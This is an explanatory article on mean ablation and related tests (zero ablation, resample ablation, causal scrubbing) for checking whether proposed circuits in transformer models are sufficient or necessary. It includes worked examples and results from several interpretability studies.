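# Mean ablation as a test of neural network circuits: keeping chosen nodes and fixing the rest at their average activation

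## What does it mean to keep some nodes of a network and freeze the rest?

Mean ablation tests whether a small part of a neural network is enough to produce some behaviour of the whole. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers in this field often claim that a few components, called a *circuit*, carry out a particular task, such as closing a string of code with the right kind of quotation mark or picking which of two people a sentence should name next. To check such a claim, they let the circuit run as usual, hold every other component at its average value over a set of inputs, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The word *ablation* comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue.

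### Nodes, activations and the parts of a transformer

One can describe any neural network as a graph in which each node is a unit of computation and a connection runs from node A to node B wherever B uses A's result. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) describes a model as a graph without loops, with the input at one end, the output at the other and the intermediate computations between them. Each node's value for a given input is its *activation*, which may be a single number or a vector. Most activations change when the input changes. The test concerns this variation, because a node whose value never changed could not carry any information about the input to the nodes after it.

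The networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, for how well it would fit as the next one. Four of its parts come up again and again:

- The *residual stream* is a running sum, one vector for each token position, which starts as an encoding of the token and to which every later component adds its output.
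- An *attention head* moves information between positions: it compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each position up to that point, and brings over a blend of the *value* vectors, weighted by how well query and key match.
- An *MLP neuron* (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) works at one position at a time, passing a weighted sum of the stream's entries through a nonlinear function and adding the result back along a fixed direction.
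- *Normalisation* rescales the stream to a standard size before a head or an MLP reads it.

The researcher chooses which of these count as nodes. Li and his co-authors divided GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, into 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller nodes: single neurons, single channels (entries) of a head's query, key or value vector, and single reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Most of the paper's models have heads 16 channels wide, so a head that Li and his co-authors would count as one node contains 48 query, key and value nodes.

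The choice of what counts as a node can change the apparent size of a circuit by orders of magnitude. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the nodes that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For the same model and task, they needed about a hundred times fewer nodes when they counted the activations inside each MLP block than when they counted the entries of the block's output. A claim that "200 nodes suffice" therefore means little without a definition of a node.

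### Freezing a node at its mean

Give every node a switch $m$, which is 1 if the node is to be kept and 0 if it is to be frozen. The full list of switches is the *mask*. Write $x$ for the activation that the node would compute on the current input, and $\mu$ for its average activation over a chosen set of inputs, the *reference dataset*. Mean ablation replaces $x$ by

$$m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot \mu$$

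The formula returns $x$ when $m = 1$, so the node works normally, and $\mu$ when $m = 0$, whatever the input. If the activation is a vector, $\mu$ is the average vector. Li and his co-authors apply this formula to single connections instead of nodes, so that node B can receive A's average while node C still receives A's real value. When $m$ applies to the whole node, setting it to 0 sends the average to everything downstream.

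Before freezing any nodes, the researcher measures each frozen node's average activation over ordinary runs of the intact network. The network still recomputes each kept node from its current inputs, including any frozen values.

Suppose a network takes a number $u$ as input. Node A computes $2u$, node B computes $u + 1$, and node C, the output, computes A − B. The reference dataset contains two inputs, $u = 1$ and $u = 3$, so B takes the values 2 and 4, and its mean is 3. If we freeze B at this mean and run the network on $u = 3$, A is still 6, but B is 3 instead of 4, so C is 3 instead of 2. C changes even though it isn't frozen, because it depends on B. If we also froze C, the output would be C's mean, 1, on every input.

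When most nodes in a large network are frozen, information about the current input can reach the output only through the kept nodes, which makes the test informative. But a kept node late in the network may well receive a combination of values that never occurs in normal use.

Freezing whole nodes also leaves open every connection between kept nodes, including any that are missing from the researcher's diagram of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore argue that anyone who specifies a circuit by its connections should test it by ablating connections. A node-level test provides evidence about which nodes belong in the circuit, but much weaker evidence about how they are connected.

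In a language model, the same head or neuron runs once at every token position in the text. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron at position 3 and the same neuron at position 7 as two nodes, so one can be kept while the other is frozen. Gao and colleagues either keep or freeze each unit across all positions and all prompts. This is stricter, because a head that matters at only one word must still be kept everywhere or frozen everywhere.

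### Keep-only and knock-out

Researchers can use a mask in two opposite experiments. In a *keep-only test*, they freeze everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, to test whether the circuit is sufficient for it. In a *knock-out test*, they freeze the circuit, leave the rest of the network running, and check whether the behaviour disappears, to test whether the circuit is necessary.

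A node can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose that nodes A and B each detect some evidence, that a final gate combines their outputs, and that a frozen detector counts as "no evidence". If the gate is an OR, A is sufficient, because the gate still fires when it should if A is kept and B is frozen. A is not necessary, because B can still make the gate fire when A is frozen. If the gate is an AND, A is necessary, because the gate can't fire when A is frozen, but keeping A alone is not sufficient to make it fire. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same two gates to show this for a wider family of interventions, and note that both patterns occur in real transformers. An AND arises when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when several heads do redundant work.

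Li and his co-authors compare a sufficient set to a path through the graph from input to output, and a necessary set to a cut across it. They looked for a cut that would stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text. Mean-ablating 84 of the model's 11,611 connections lowered the average toxicity score of its continuations of toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.280, without raising its loss on ordinary web text. This is a respectable, though partial, knock-out result, but it gives no reason to think that those 84 connections could generate toxic text by themselves.

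The two tests also give different results in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, each circuit limited to 20 neurons. In 14 of the 16 cases, the circuit alone retained at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to the right word. Ablating the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. So at least three of the circuits could produce the word but weren't necessary for it, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. Because the results can differ, Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their circuits, and they report that ablating the few nodes involved severely damages performance.

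### Putting a number on what survives

Both tests need a measure of the behaviour. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, this is usually the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many inputs. Zero means no preference on average, and a larger number means a stronger preference for the right answer.

The simplest *faithfulness score* divides the logit difference of the network with only the kept set running by that of the full network. Take a full network that scores 4.0 and a kept set that scores 3.3:

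$$\frac{\text{kept}}{\text{full}} = \frac{3.3}{4.0} = 0.825$$

This ratio gives the kept set credit for anything that the network would have managed with no working nodes at all. Suppose that, with every node frozen, the logit difference is still 0.5. An empty circuit would then earn 0.5/4.0, or 0.125, for doing nothing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract the all-frozen result from both numbers:

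$$\frac{\text{kept} - \text{all frozen}}{\text{full} - \text{all frozen}} = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.80$$

Marks and colleagues think of a network with every node frozen as having information about the task in general but none about the particular input. On their scale, this empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1.

The effect of the correction depends on the data. A fully frozen network gives the same logits for every question, so if each of the two answers is right equally often, its logit differences average to zero and the two formulas agree. If one answer is right more often, the formulas give different results, especially for weak circuits. In the example, the gap is 0.125 for the empty circuit and 0.025 for the kept set.

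Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the frozen nodes were, on balance, pushing the full network away from the right answer, the kept nodes will do better than the full network and score above 1. A score of 1.3 is therefore a mismatch with the full network, just as 0.7 is, although it may look like a success. The kept nodes will score below 0 on the plain ratio if their output favors the wrong answer.

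The normalised formula also works for knock-outs. The result with the circuit frozen and the rest of the network running replaces the "kept" term, and the ideal score is near 0. If knocking out the circuit in the example left a logit difference of 1.2, the score would be (1.2 − 0.5)/3.5, or 0.20. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both call this score *completeness*, although a lower score is better.

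Many experiments exempt part of the network from freezing. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early nodes tend to handle specific words that may not appear in the evaluation data. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a test of neurons for arithmetic in which all the attention heads, and all the neurons before layer 16, run normally. But its all-frozen baseline freezes those heads and early neurons too. An empty set of neurons could therefore score above 0 because of the heads alone, so part of a circuit's score may come from outside the circuit. It is safer to treat any such score as describing the kept nodes together with the exempt parts of the network.

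### A first example: who gets the drink?

The best-known use of the method is also one of the earliest on a real language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Most people would find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and say the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that the network does something similar, using 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

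The test sentences came from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler word was one token long, so the fifth token of one sentence lined up with the fifth token of any other from the same template. Averaging a head's output at each position therefore made sense.

Wang and colleagues computed the averages from different sentences, which followed the same templates but had three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name is repeated in these sentences, and there is no single right answer. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have kept that information and helped the circuit. Wang and colleagues also averaged each template separately, because a position that contains a verb in one template may contain a name in another. According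 to Miller and colleagues, each template's average came from around seven sentences.

To run the keep-only test, Wang and colleagues fed in an ordinary two-name sentence. For each head at each token position outside the circuit, they replaced the output with its three-name average for that template and position. The 26 heads in the circuit computed normally at their assigned positions. The researchers then took the difference between the two names' logits and averaged it over many sentences.

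The full GPT-2 small model has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on the task and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit's mean logit difference is 3.10, which is 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. A logit difference of 3.56 favours the right name by about 35 to 1, and one of 3.10 by about 22 to 1, so the circuit still clearly does the task despite a real loss.

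Wang and colleagues report that the circuit makes up 1.1% of the network, counting each head at each token position as a separate node. Counted by heads, it is 26 out of 144, or 18%. All twelve MLP blocks and the normalisation ran normally throughout. The MLP blocks contribute to the task, since the model could no longer do it once Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads and all twelve MLP blocks working together.

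*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% above. The difference is probably due to scoring, since it is easier for the correct name to beat one rival name than the whole vocabulary. The 87% is an early result, and when Miller and colleagues re-examined it in 2024, they found that it changes a good deal with seemingly minor changes to the ablation procedure.

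## Why freeze a node at its average instead of at zero?

Several early circuit studies switched a node off by setting its activation to zero, the simplest replacement. But for most nodes, zero is just another value and doesn't mean "no information". Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 10. During training, the later layers adapted to an input of about 10, which now works much like one of their biases (the fixed numbers that a layer adds whatever the input). Setting the neuron to zero removes both the constant 10 and the small variation around it, and only that variation can carry information about the current input. If the network then fails, either loss could be the cause. Freezing the neuron at its mean removes only the variation.

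### Separating the information from the constant

A short calculation separates the two losses. Suppose a later unit reads the node through a weight $w$, so that the node contributes $wx$ to the unit's input. If we replace $x$ by a constant $c$, the contribution becomes $wc$, and the error on any one input is $w(x - c)$. With $\mu$ for the node's mean and $\mathrm{Var}$ for its variance, the average squared error is

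$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^2(x-c)^2\right] = w^2\left(\mathrm{Var} + (\mu - c)^2\right)$$

To derive this, split $x - c$ into $(x - \mu) + (\mu - c)$, square it, and take the average. The square of the first part averages to the variance, the square of the second is a fixed number, and the cross term averages to zero because $x - \mu$ does. The variance is the error from removing the information, and it is the same for every constant $c$. The term $(\mu - c)^2$ is the error added by the choice of constant, and it is zero only when $c = \mu$.

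Suppose a node alternates between 9 and 11, with $w = 1$, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 1. Freezing it at the mean gives a mean squared error of 1, while freezing it at zero gives 1 + 100, or 101. Nearly all of the error from zeroing comes from removing the constant 10, so someone who saw only the 101 would wrongly think that the node carried vital information. A node stuck at exactly 10 carries no information, yet zeroing it would still give an error of 100.

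Miller and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the objection that the zero point is arbitrary. In the same example, we can subtract 10 from the node's output, so that it alternates between −1 and 1, and add 10 to the bias of the unit that receives it. The network still computes the same function. Zeroing the node now gives an error of 1 instead of 101, even though a measure of a node's importance shouldn't depend on which side of a connection holds a constant. Freezing the node at its mean gives an error of 1 in both versions.

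How much this matters varies from node to node. The extra error from using zero, divided by the error from removing the information, is $\mu^2/\mathrm{Var}$. This ratio is 100 for the node above, but only 0.01 for a node with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, for which the two replacements are practically the same.

The derivation assumes a single frozen node, a linear reader and squared error, and real tests depart from all three assumptions. When a researcher freezes several nodes that feed the same unit, their errors add up before squaring, and the cost becomes

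$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right) + \left(\sum_i w_i(\mu_i - c_i)\right)^2$$

The means are still among the best values to freeze the nodes at, but the total damage is no longer the sum of the damage from freezing each node alone. If two nodes have equal weights and always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, freezing both does no damage, although freezing either one alone does.

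The mean can lose its advantage over zero when a later neuron responds nonlinearly to the node. Suppose a node is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later neuron fires only when the node exceeds 4. The mean is 5, so the neuron fires on every input under mean ablation and on none under zero ablation, and each method is wrong on half of the inputs.

Whether the mean is a better constant than zero also depends on how error is measured. Suppose a node is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, so its mean is 1. The average squared error is 9 if the node is fixed at its mean and 10 if it is fixed at zero. The average absolute error is 1.8 at the mean but only 1 at zero, because zero is exactly right on nine of the ten inputs. The usual loss for language models depends instead on the probability of the right token, and the best constant for that loss may be neither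 the mean nor zero. The derivation is therefore a reason to expect the mean to do better than zero, especially for nodes whose values are far from zero, but it doesn't prove that this will happen in a whole network.

### A query that hardly changes

Gao and colleagues found a node of this kind in one of their weight-sparse transformers, small models trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. The task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this mainly with one attention head in layer 10. The head's key is large at the opening quotation mark, its value differs between single and double quotation marks, and its query at the last token is positive and looks the same for every input. Because the head multiplies query by key, a positive query makes it attend to the opening mark, and it then copies the mark's type to the output.

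To check that the query was constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Setting the query to zero instead raised the loss by 0.000147, 5.7 times as much. The query carries almost no information about the input, but the head still needs it to be positive. A query of zero makes every product with a key zero, so this channel can no longer single out the opening quotation mark.

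Both numbers are tiny, as expected for a single channel and a loss averaged over all kinds of Python code, in most of which no string is open. Gao and colleagues describe the replacement only as a constant value, which need not be the mean. The check therefore shows that a suitable constant works better than zero for this node, but not that the mean is the best constant.

Whether the query belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. A full account of how the model closes strings would have to include the query, because the head can't find the opening mark without it. An account of how information about the mark travels to the output could treat the query as a fixed setting. Researchers will tend to get the first account if they zero nodes and the second if they freeze them at their means.

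### One program, two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues write that, in general, mean ablation and resample ablation (which replaces a node's activation with its activation on another input) delete information that varies across the reference dataset and preserve information that is constant across it. Their example is the indirect-object task, where the next word should be a name in both the original sentences and Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences. Averages over the three-name sentences therefore preserve the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who also wants to find the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all.

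To find a head that raises the logits of all names equally, a researcher would have to change the score as well as the replacement value. The usual score for this task is the logit difference between two names, which such a head would leave unchanged.

Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, to get a case in which the right answer is known. Because these models are compiled rather than trained, researchers know exactly what algorithm they run. Their program, X-Proportion, gives at each position the share of the characters so far that are an "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each. It doesn't use the first head or the second MLP, so only four nodes matter: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

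The second head is connected directly to the input, but the model uses only the positional encoding from this connection. The encoding marks each token's place in the sequence and doesn't depend on the characters, so the third token has the same one in every input. If we replace what the connection carries with what it would carry for another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, the head receives the same positional encoding and the output stays correct. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. If we instead set what it carries to zero, the head loses the positions and the computation fails, so by this test the connection is necessary.

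Miller and colleagues don't treat either circuit as the true one. The right circuit depends on whether the task includes working out the positions, and we can't tell that from a list of prompts.

The disagreement had already affected a published benchmark. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and a second compiled program, which reverses a sequence, to compare three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. All three used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the connections needed under zero ablation. The benchmark therefore penalized them for leaving out connections that the model didn't need under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to judge connections instead of nodes, then scored all three against the connections needed under resample ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly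 on both programs. These are toy models with a handful of connections, so the result is little evidence of how often the problem arises in trained networks, but it does show that scoring a sound method against a different type of ablation can make it look faulty.

Whether mean ablation gives the same result as resample ablation or zero ablation here depends on how we take the average. Suppose the positional encoding is simply the position number, from 1 to 5. If we average each position separately, every token's average equals its real value. Freezing the connection at these averages changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary, as it does under resample ablation. If we take one average over all positions, every token gets a 3 and the head can't distinguish positions, so the result matches zero ablation instead. Wang and colleagues averaged each position separately, so purely positional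 information passed through their frozen heads unchanged.

### Where zero is a sensible choice

Zero ablation suits the question of how a network produces a behaviour from nothing, because the answer has to include the components that supply the constants. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used zero ablation for a keep-only test on ESM2-8M, a small model that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When the first amino acid was hidden, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences, many of them shuffled or random.

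They traced this prediction to a head in the last layer, which reads from a marker token placed before every sequence and writes a signal in favour of methionine. They then zeroed everything outside a candidate circuit, at every position. With everything else zeroed, the circuit also needed the MLPs of three early layers. It predicted methionine every time when these MLPs ran at both the marker and the hidden amino acid, but never when they ran at only one of the two.

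Zero ablation revealed these MLPs' contribution at the marker, where they help build a representation that stays almost the same wherever the hidden amino acid lies in the sequence. Mean ablation would have preserved that representation to the extent that it is also stable across proteins, so the circuit might have appeared not to need the MLPs there.

In the same experiment, the isolated circuit predicted methionine in 41% of cases at positions inside the sequence, where the full model never does. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other circuits normally override the methionine signal at those positions, and that it emerges when they are removed. But zeroing those circuits also removed any constant that they supplied. If some of them suppress methionine by a constant amount regardless of the sequence, losing that constant would have a similar effect. It would also fit their observation that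 the isolated circuit predicts methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model does. Freezing the same components at their means would help to separate the explanations, because it would preserve the constant suppression.

Independent evidence clearly shows that competing signals exist, although the 41% may also reflect other effects. When Jedryszek and Crook put a chain of the amino acid alanine after the hidden position, the logit for alanine rose with the length of the chain, while the logit for methionine stayed roughly level. Alanine's logit overtook methionine's once the chain reached nine or ten alanines.

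Zero is also a fair choice when the architecture makes it a real "off" state. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, an activation function at each node location generally keeps the largest quarter of values by magnitude and sets the rest to exactly zero. For such nodes, zero is the most common value, and the average is a value they may rarely or never take, as with the node above that was 0 on nine inputs out of ten.

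Gao and colleagues also chose RMSNorm as their normalisation so that zero would keep a special meaning in the residual stream. RMSNorm only rescales a vector, so an entry of zero stays zero. LayerNorm, the standard kind, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which turns 0, 4 and 8 into −4, 0 and 4. The entry that was "off" is now negative, and the middle one has become zero. The objection that the zero point is arbitrary is therefore much weaker for a network that uses RMSNorm, but Gao and colleagues still froze nodes at their means when they searched for circuits.

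### Two recent comparisons

Sometimes the choice between the average and zero makes no difference. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models sums with answers one too large, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum such as "3+3=". A model that learns the pattern answers 7. In Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, they identified six attention heads that carry the extra "+1" from the examples to the new sum. The intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time after 16 examples.

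Ye and colleagues then knocked out the six heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a matching prompt in which the sums were correct. The model went back to ordinary arithmetic, with 0% off-by-one answers and 100% ordinary ones. Knocking out six random heads had little effect. Zero ablation and mean ablation over 100 prompts of ordinary addition both gave the same result as the matching prompts.

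This agreement is good evidence that the six heads are necessary, but weaker evidence about how the replacements compare. The knock-out left 666 of the model's 672 heads running, and ordinary addition is the natural fallback once the "+1" has gone. Accuracies of 0% and 100% can also hide differences in the logits. There probably were some, because Ye and colleagues found that these heads promote the correct sum in ordinary addition. Unlike zero, the mean and the matched replacement would have added some of that support.

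Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, found a case where the choice matters a lot. They studied how two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, classify text as positive, negative or neutral in Indonesian and four regional languages of Indonesia. The circuits contained on average 63 of the smaller model's 512 attention heads and 53 of the larger model's 672. They compared each circuit with three control groups of the same size: the heads with the lowest relevance scores for the task, heads with scores near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit.

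In their main tests, they froze each head at its mean over a set of Indonesian examples with equal numbers of each label. As a check, they repeated the tests with zero ablation. The keep-only columns below show the percentage of the full model's accuracy that was retained, and the knock-out columns show the percentage lost, both averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Heads | Keep-only, mean | Keep-only, zero | Knock-out, mean | Knock-out, zero |
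|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Circuit | 89.1 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| 1B | Lowest relevance | 59.5 | 47.2 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| 1B | Relevance near zero | 61.1 | 43.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1B | Random | 62.0 | 54.6 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
| 3B | Circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| 3B | Lowest relevance | 61.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| 3B | Relevance near zero | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 3B | Random | 62.2 | 52.0 | 3.1 | −1.8 |

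With mean ablation, the keep-only test clearly separates the circuits from the controls, which all score about 60%. A score well above 0 is expected, because a model that ignored the text would still sometimes pick the right one of the three labels. With zero ablation, the smaller model's circuit is only two points ahead of random heads, and in the larger model the heads with relevance near zero beat the circuit by 69.9 to 64.0 overall and by 93 to 59 on Buginese texts. The controls also vary more under zero ablation, with a spread of 10.7 points in the smaller model and 17.9 in the larger, compared with 2.4 and 1.1 under mean ablation.

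In the knock-out test, the circuit ranks first in every comparison of averages, so Nur'aini and colleagues consider that test the more informative of the two under zero ablation. They suggest that a high keep-only score can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering with the answer.

The formula for several frozen nodes also shows that zeroing can disturb the model more when a test freezes more heads. In the smaller model, a keep-only test freezes about 449 heads, while a knock-out test freezes only 63. Suppose each head supplies a constant of 0.1 to some later unit. If all the constants have the same sign, zeroing 449 heads shifts that unit by 44.9 and zeroing 63 heads shifts it by 6.3. If the signs are random, the typical shifts are about 2.1 and 0.8. Either way, the keep-only test disturbs the unit more, and the size of the disturbance depends on which heads are kept.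 Two kept sets with equally little information about the text could then get quite different scores. Ye and colleagues froze only six heads, so their experiment had a much lower risk of this problem.

The comparison favours the mean in one respect. Nur'aini and colleagues scored each head by how strongly its departure from its mean activation supports the correct label, then pruned each circuit partly by its keep-only score under mean ablation. We should expect a circuit selected this way to lose some of its lead under any other replacement. But they didn't prune the control groups for a good score under mean ablation, so this bias can't easily explain why the controls agree so closely under mean ablation and scatter under zero ablation.

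## What do resampled or fitted values test that the average does not?

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a node's activation and removes its variation, but the node may never take the mean value. In an appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) give this as one of three reasons to distrust both mean ablation and zero ablation. They wanted to test claims that a component doesn't matter for an explanation of a network.

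For that purpose they prefer *resample ablation*. The researcher runs the network on another input, chosen at random from the dataset, and replaces the node's activation on the current input with its activation on the other one. The replacement carries no information about the current input, but it is always a value the node takes on some input, and over many runs it varies as much as the node's activation does.

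### States that the network never visits

Chan and colleagues illustrate their first reason with a module whose activations are points in a plane. If the points form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. Training has shaped how later layers respond to points on the ring, but not to the middle, so the ablated network could perform better or worse than it should. Setting activations to zero has the same problem, except perhaps in networks trained with *dropout*, which randomly zeroes activations during training.

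For example, a network might have two nodes, exactly one of which is 1 on any input while the other is 0. Each is 1 half of the time. A later node computes their maximum, which is always 1, so a good test should find that the maximum doesn't depend on which of the two nodes is active.

| Replacement | Pairs that the later node receives | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
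| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Resampled separately | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Resampled together from one input | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |

Exactly one of the two earlier nodes is always 1. Mean ablation halves the output, although the later node needed no information from either of them. Resampling them separately also does damage, because both replacements are 0 a quarter of the time. Only resampling them together ensures that exactly one is still 1.

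Resampling alone doesn't keep a network in its normal states, and the researcher has to decide which nodes should share an input. Chan and colleagues treat this choice as part of the hypothesis under test. By default, they use one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed the same important node, and a new input for each important node. They don't resample every node separately, partly because anyone can rewrite a network as an equivalent one with different nodes, which would change what gets resampled separately. They also wanted the values feeding each node to keep some of their usual correlations.

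Even joint resampling creates a mismatch in a keep-only test, since the kept nodes respond to the current input while the frozen nodes hold values from another. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the values of the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that the network would almost never reach on its own. The objection to unnatural states therefore applies to both the mean and resampling, and the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of unnatural state does.

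### A shifted output and a silent module

Chan and colleagues also argue that mean ablation can affect measured performance unpredictably. They imagine a regression model whose outputs are larger when a certain module is fixed at its mean, although the module is unimportant on the data being tested. Suppose fixing the module adds 1 to every output. On inputs where the model's output is 2 too high, the error grows from 2 to 3, so the module appears important. On inputs where the output is 2 too low, the error shrinks from 2 to 1, so fixing the module appears to improve the model. Resampling avoids both mistakes because it uses values that the module normally takes, and the output is insensitive to those.

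The apparent improvement depends on how we measure performance. If we compare the ablated model's output with the full model's output instead of with the right answer, the error is 1 in both cases. Then freezing the module can never look helpful, but the module still looks more important than it is.

Chan and colleagues' remaining objection is that fixing a node at a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. In their example, a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but dropout sometimes silenced M2 during training, so the model learned to use a third module, M3, in its place. If M2's mean is zero, fixing M2 at its mean looks the same to the model as dropout. The model switches to M3 and performance barely falls, so M2 appears irrelevant. When M2 is resampled instead, it still appears to be working, so the model uses its wrong values rather than switching to M3, and performance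 drops.

They admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but it shows a real weakness in the keep-only test. M1 and M3 are sufficient for the task when M2 is silent, so a circuit made of those two would pass with mean ablation, even though the intact model does the task with M1 and M2. Of the three objections, this one most directly affects what passing the test can establish, because the unnatural value lets an incorrect circuit pass.

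### Why resampling usually costs more

Resampling is normally a harsher test than mean ablation, and the squared-error calculation shows why. Suppose a later unit reads a node through a weight $w$, and we replace the node's activation $x$ by its activation $x'$ on an independent input. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^2(x-x')^2\right] = w^2\,\mathrm{Var} + w^2\,\mathrm{Var} = 2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}$$

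Replacing $x$ with its mean gives an error of only $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}$, which comes from losing the information in $x$. Resampling doubles this error because $x'$ varies independently of the current input. For the node that alternates between 9 and 11, a resampled value is right half of the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the mean and 101 for zero.

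With several nodes, the result depends on whether they share an input. Resampling them together costs twice the variance of their weighted sum, and resampling them separately costs

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right) + \sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

In the earlier example of two nodes that always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, resampling both together does no damage, and neither does freezing both at their means. Resampling them separately causes $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}$ of damage, because their replacements no longer cancel.

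The factor of two holds only for squared error and a linear reader, but whenever the loss is a convex (upward-curving) function of the replacement value, the average loss over random values is at least the loss at their average. If the loss isn't convex, it can be lower. In the example with the maximum, the average absolute error is 0.5 with mean ablation and 0.25 with separate resampling.

### Causal scrubbing and its two demands

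Chan and colleagues used resampling as part of a larger method, *causal scrubbing*, which tests an explanation of how a network works and not just a list of nodes. The researcher writes the explanation as a second, simpler graph and matches each of its nodes with a part of the network. The explanation must then meet two demands:

- **Irrelevance:** if it claims that part of the network doesn't matter, performance must survive when that part takes its value from any other input.
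- **Interchangeability:** if it claims that a part computes a certain quantity, performance must survive when that part takes its value from any other input with the same quantity.

In an example adapted from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a node computes whether a number is greater than 3, according to the explanation being tested. When the input is 5, we can replace the node's activation with its activation on 7 or 9, but not on 2. If replacing it with the activation on 9 changes the result, the node must carry more information than the explanation accounts for.

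A keep-only test with mean ablation does not require activations to be interchangeable. The kept nodes compute whatever they normally would, so the circuit can pass even if the researcher has completely misunderstood what those nodes do.

The scrubbing algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part of the network, it picks a random input that agrees with the previous one on the claimed quantity. Chan and colleagues prove that this makes the combination of inputs as random as possible (maximum-entropy) while still giving each node of the explanation its usual joint distribution of incoming values.

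They score the result as the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the model's outputs. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed network has the same average loss as the original. A score of 0% means that its loss equals the shuffled loss, which is worse than that of a calibrated guess because the shuffled model makes confident wrong predictions. An explanation would therefore score above zero even if the scrubbed network did only as well as a calibrated guess. Chan and colleagues say that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and use it mainly to compare explanations.

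*Practical Pitfalls* reports tests of causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose true workings were known. One graph added four random digits in a particular order, and 24 explanations each gave a different order. Explanations equivalent to the true one had a scrubbed loss of about zero, and explanations that were more wrong had higher losses. Shuffling the labels gave a mean squared error of 68.2, close to the 66 predicted for an independent sample, which is twice the variance of a sum of four random digits.

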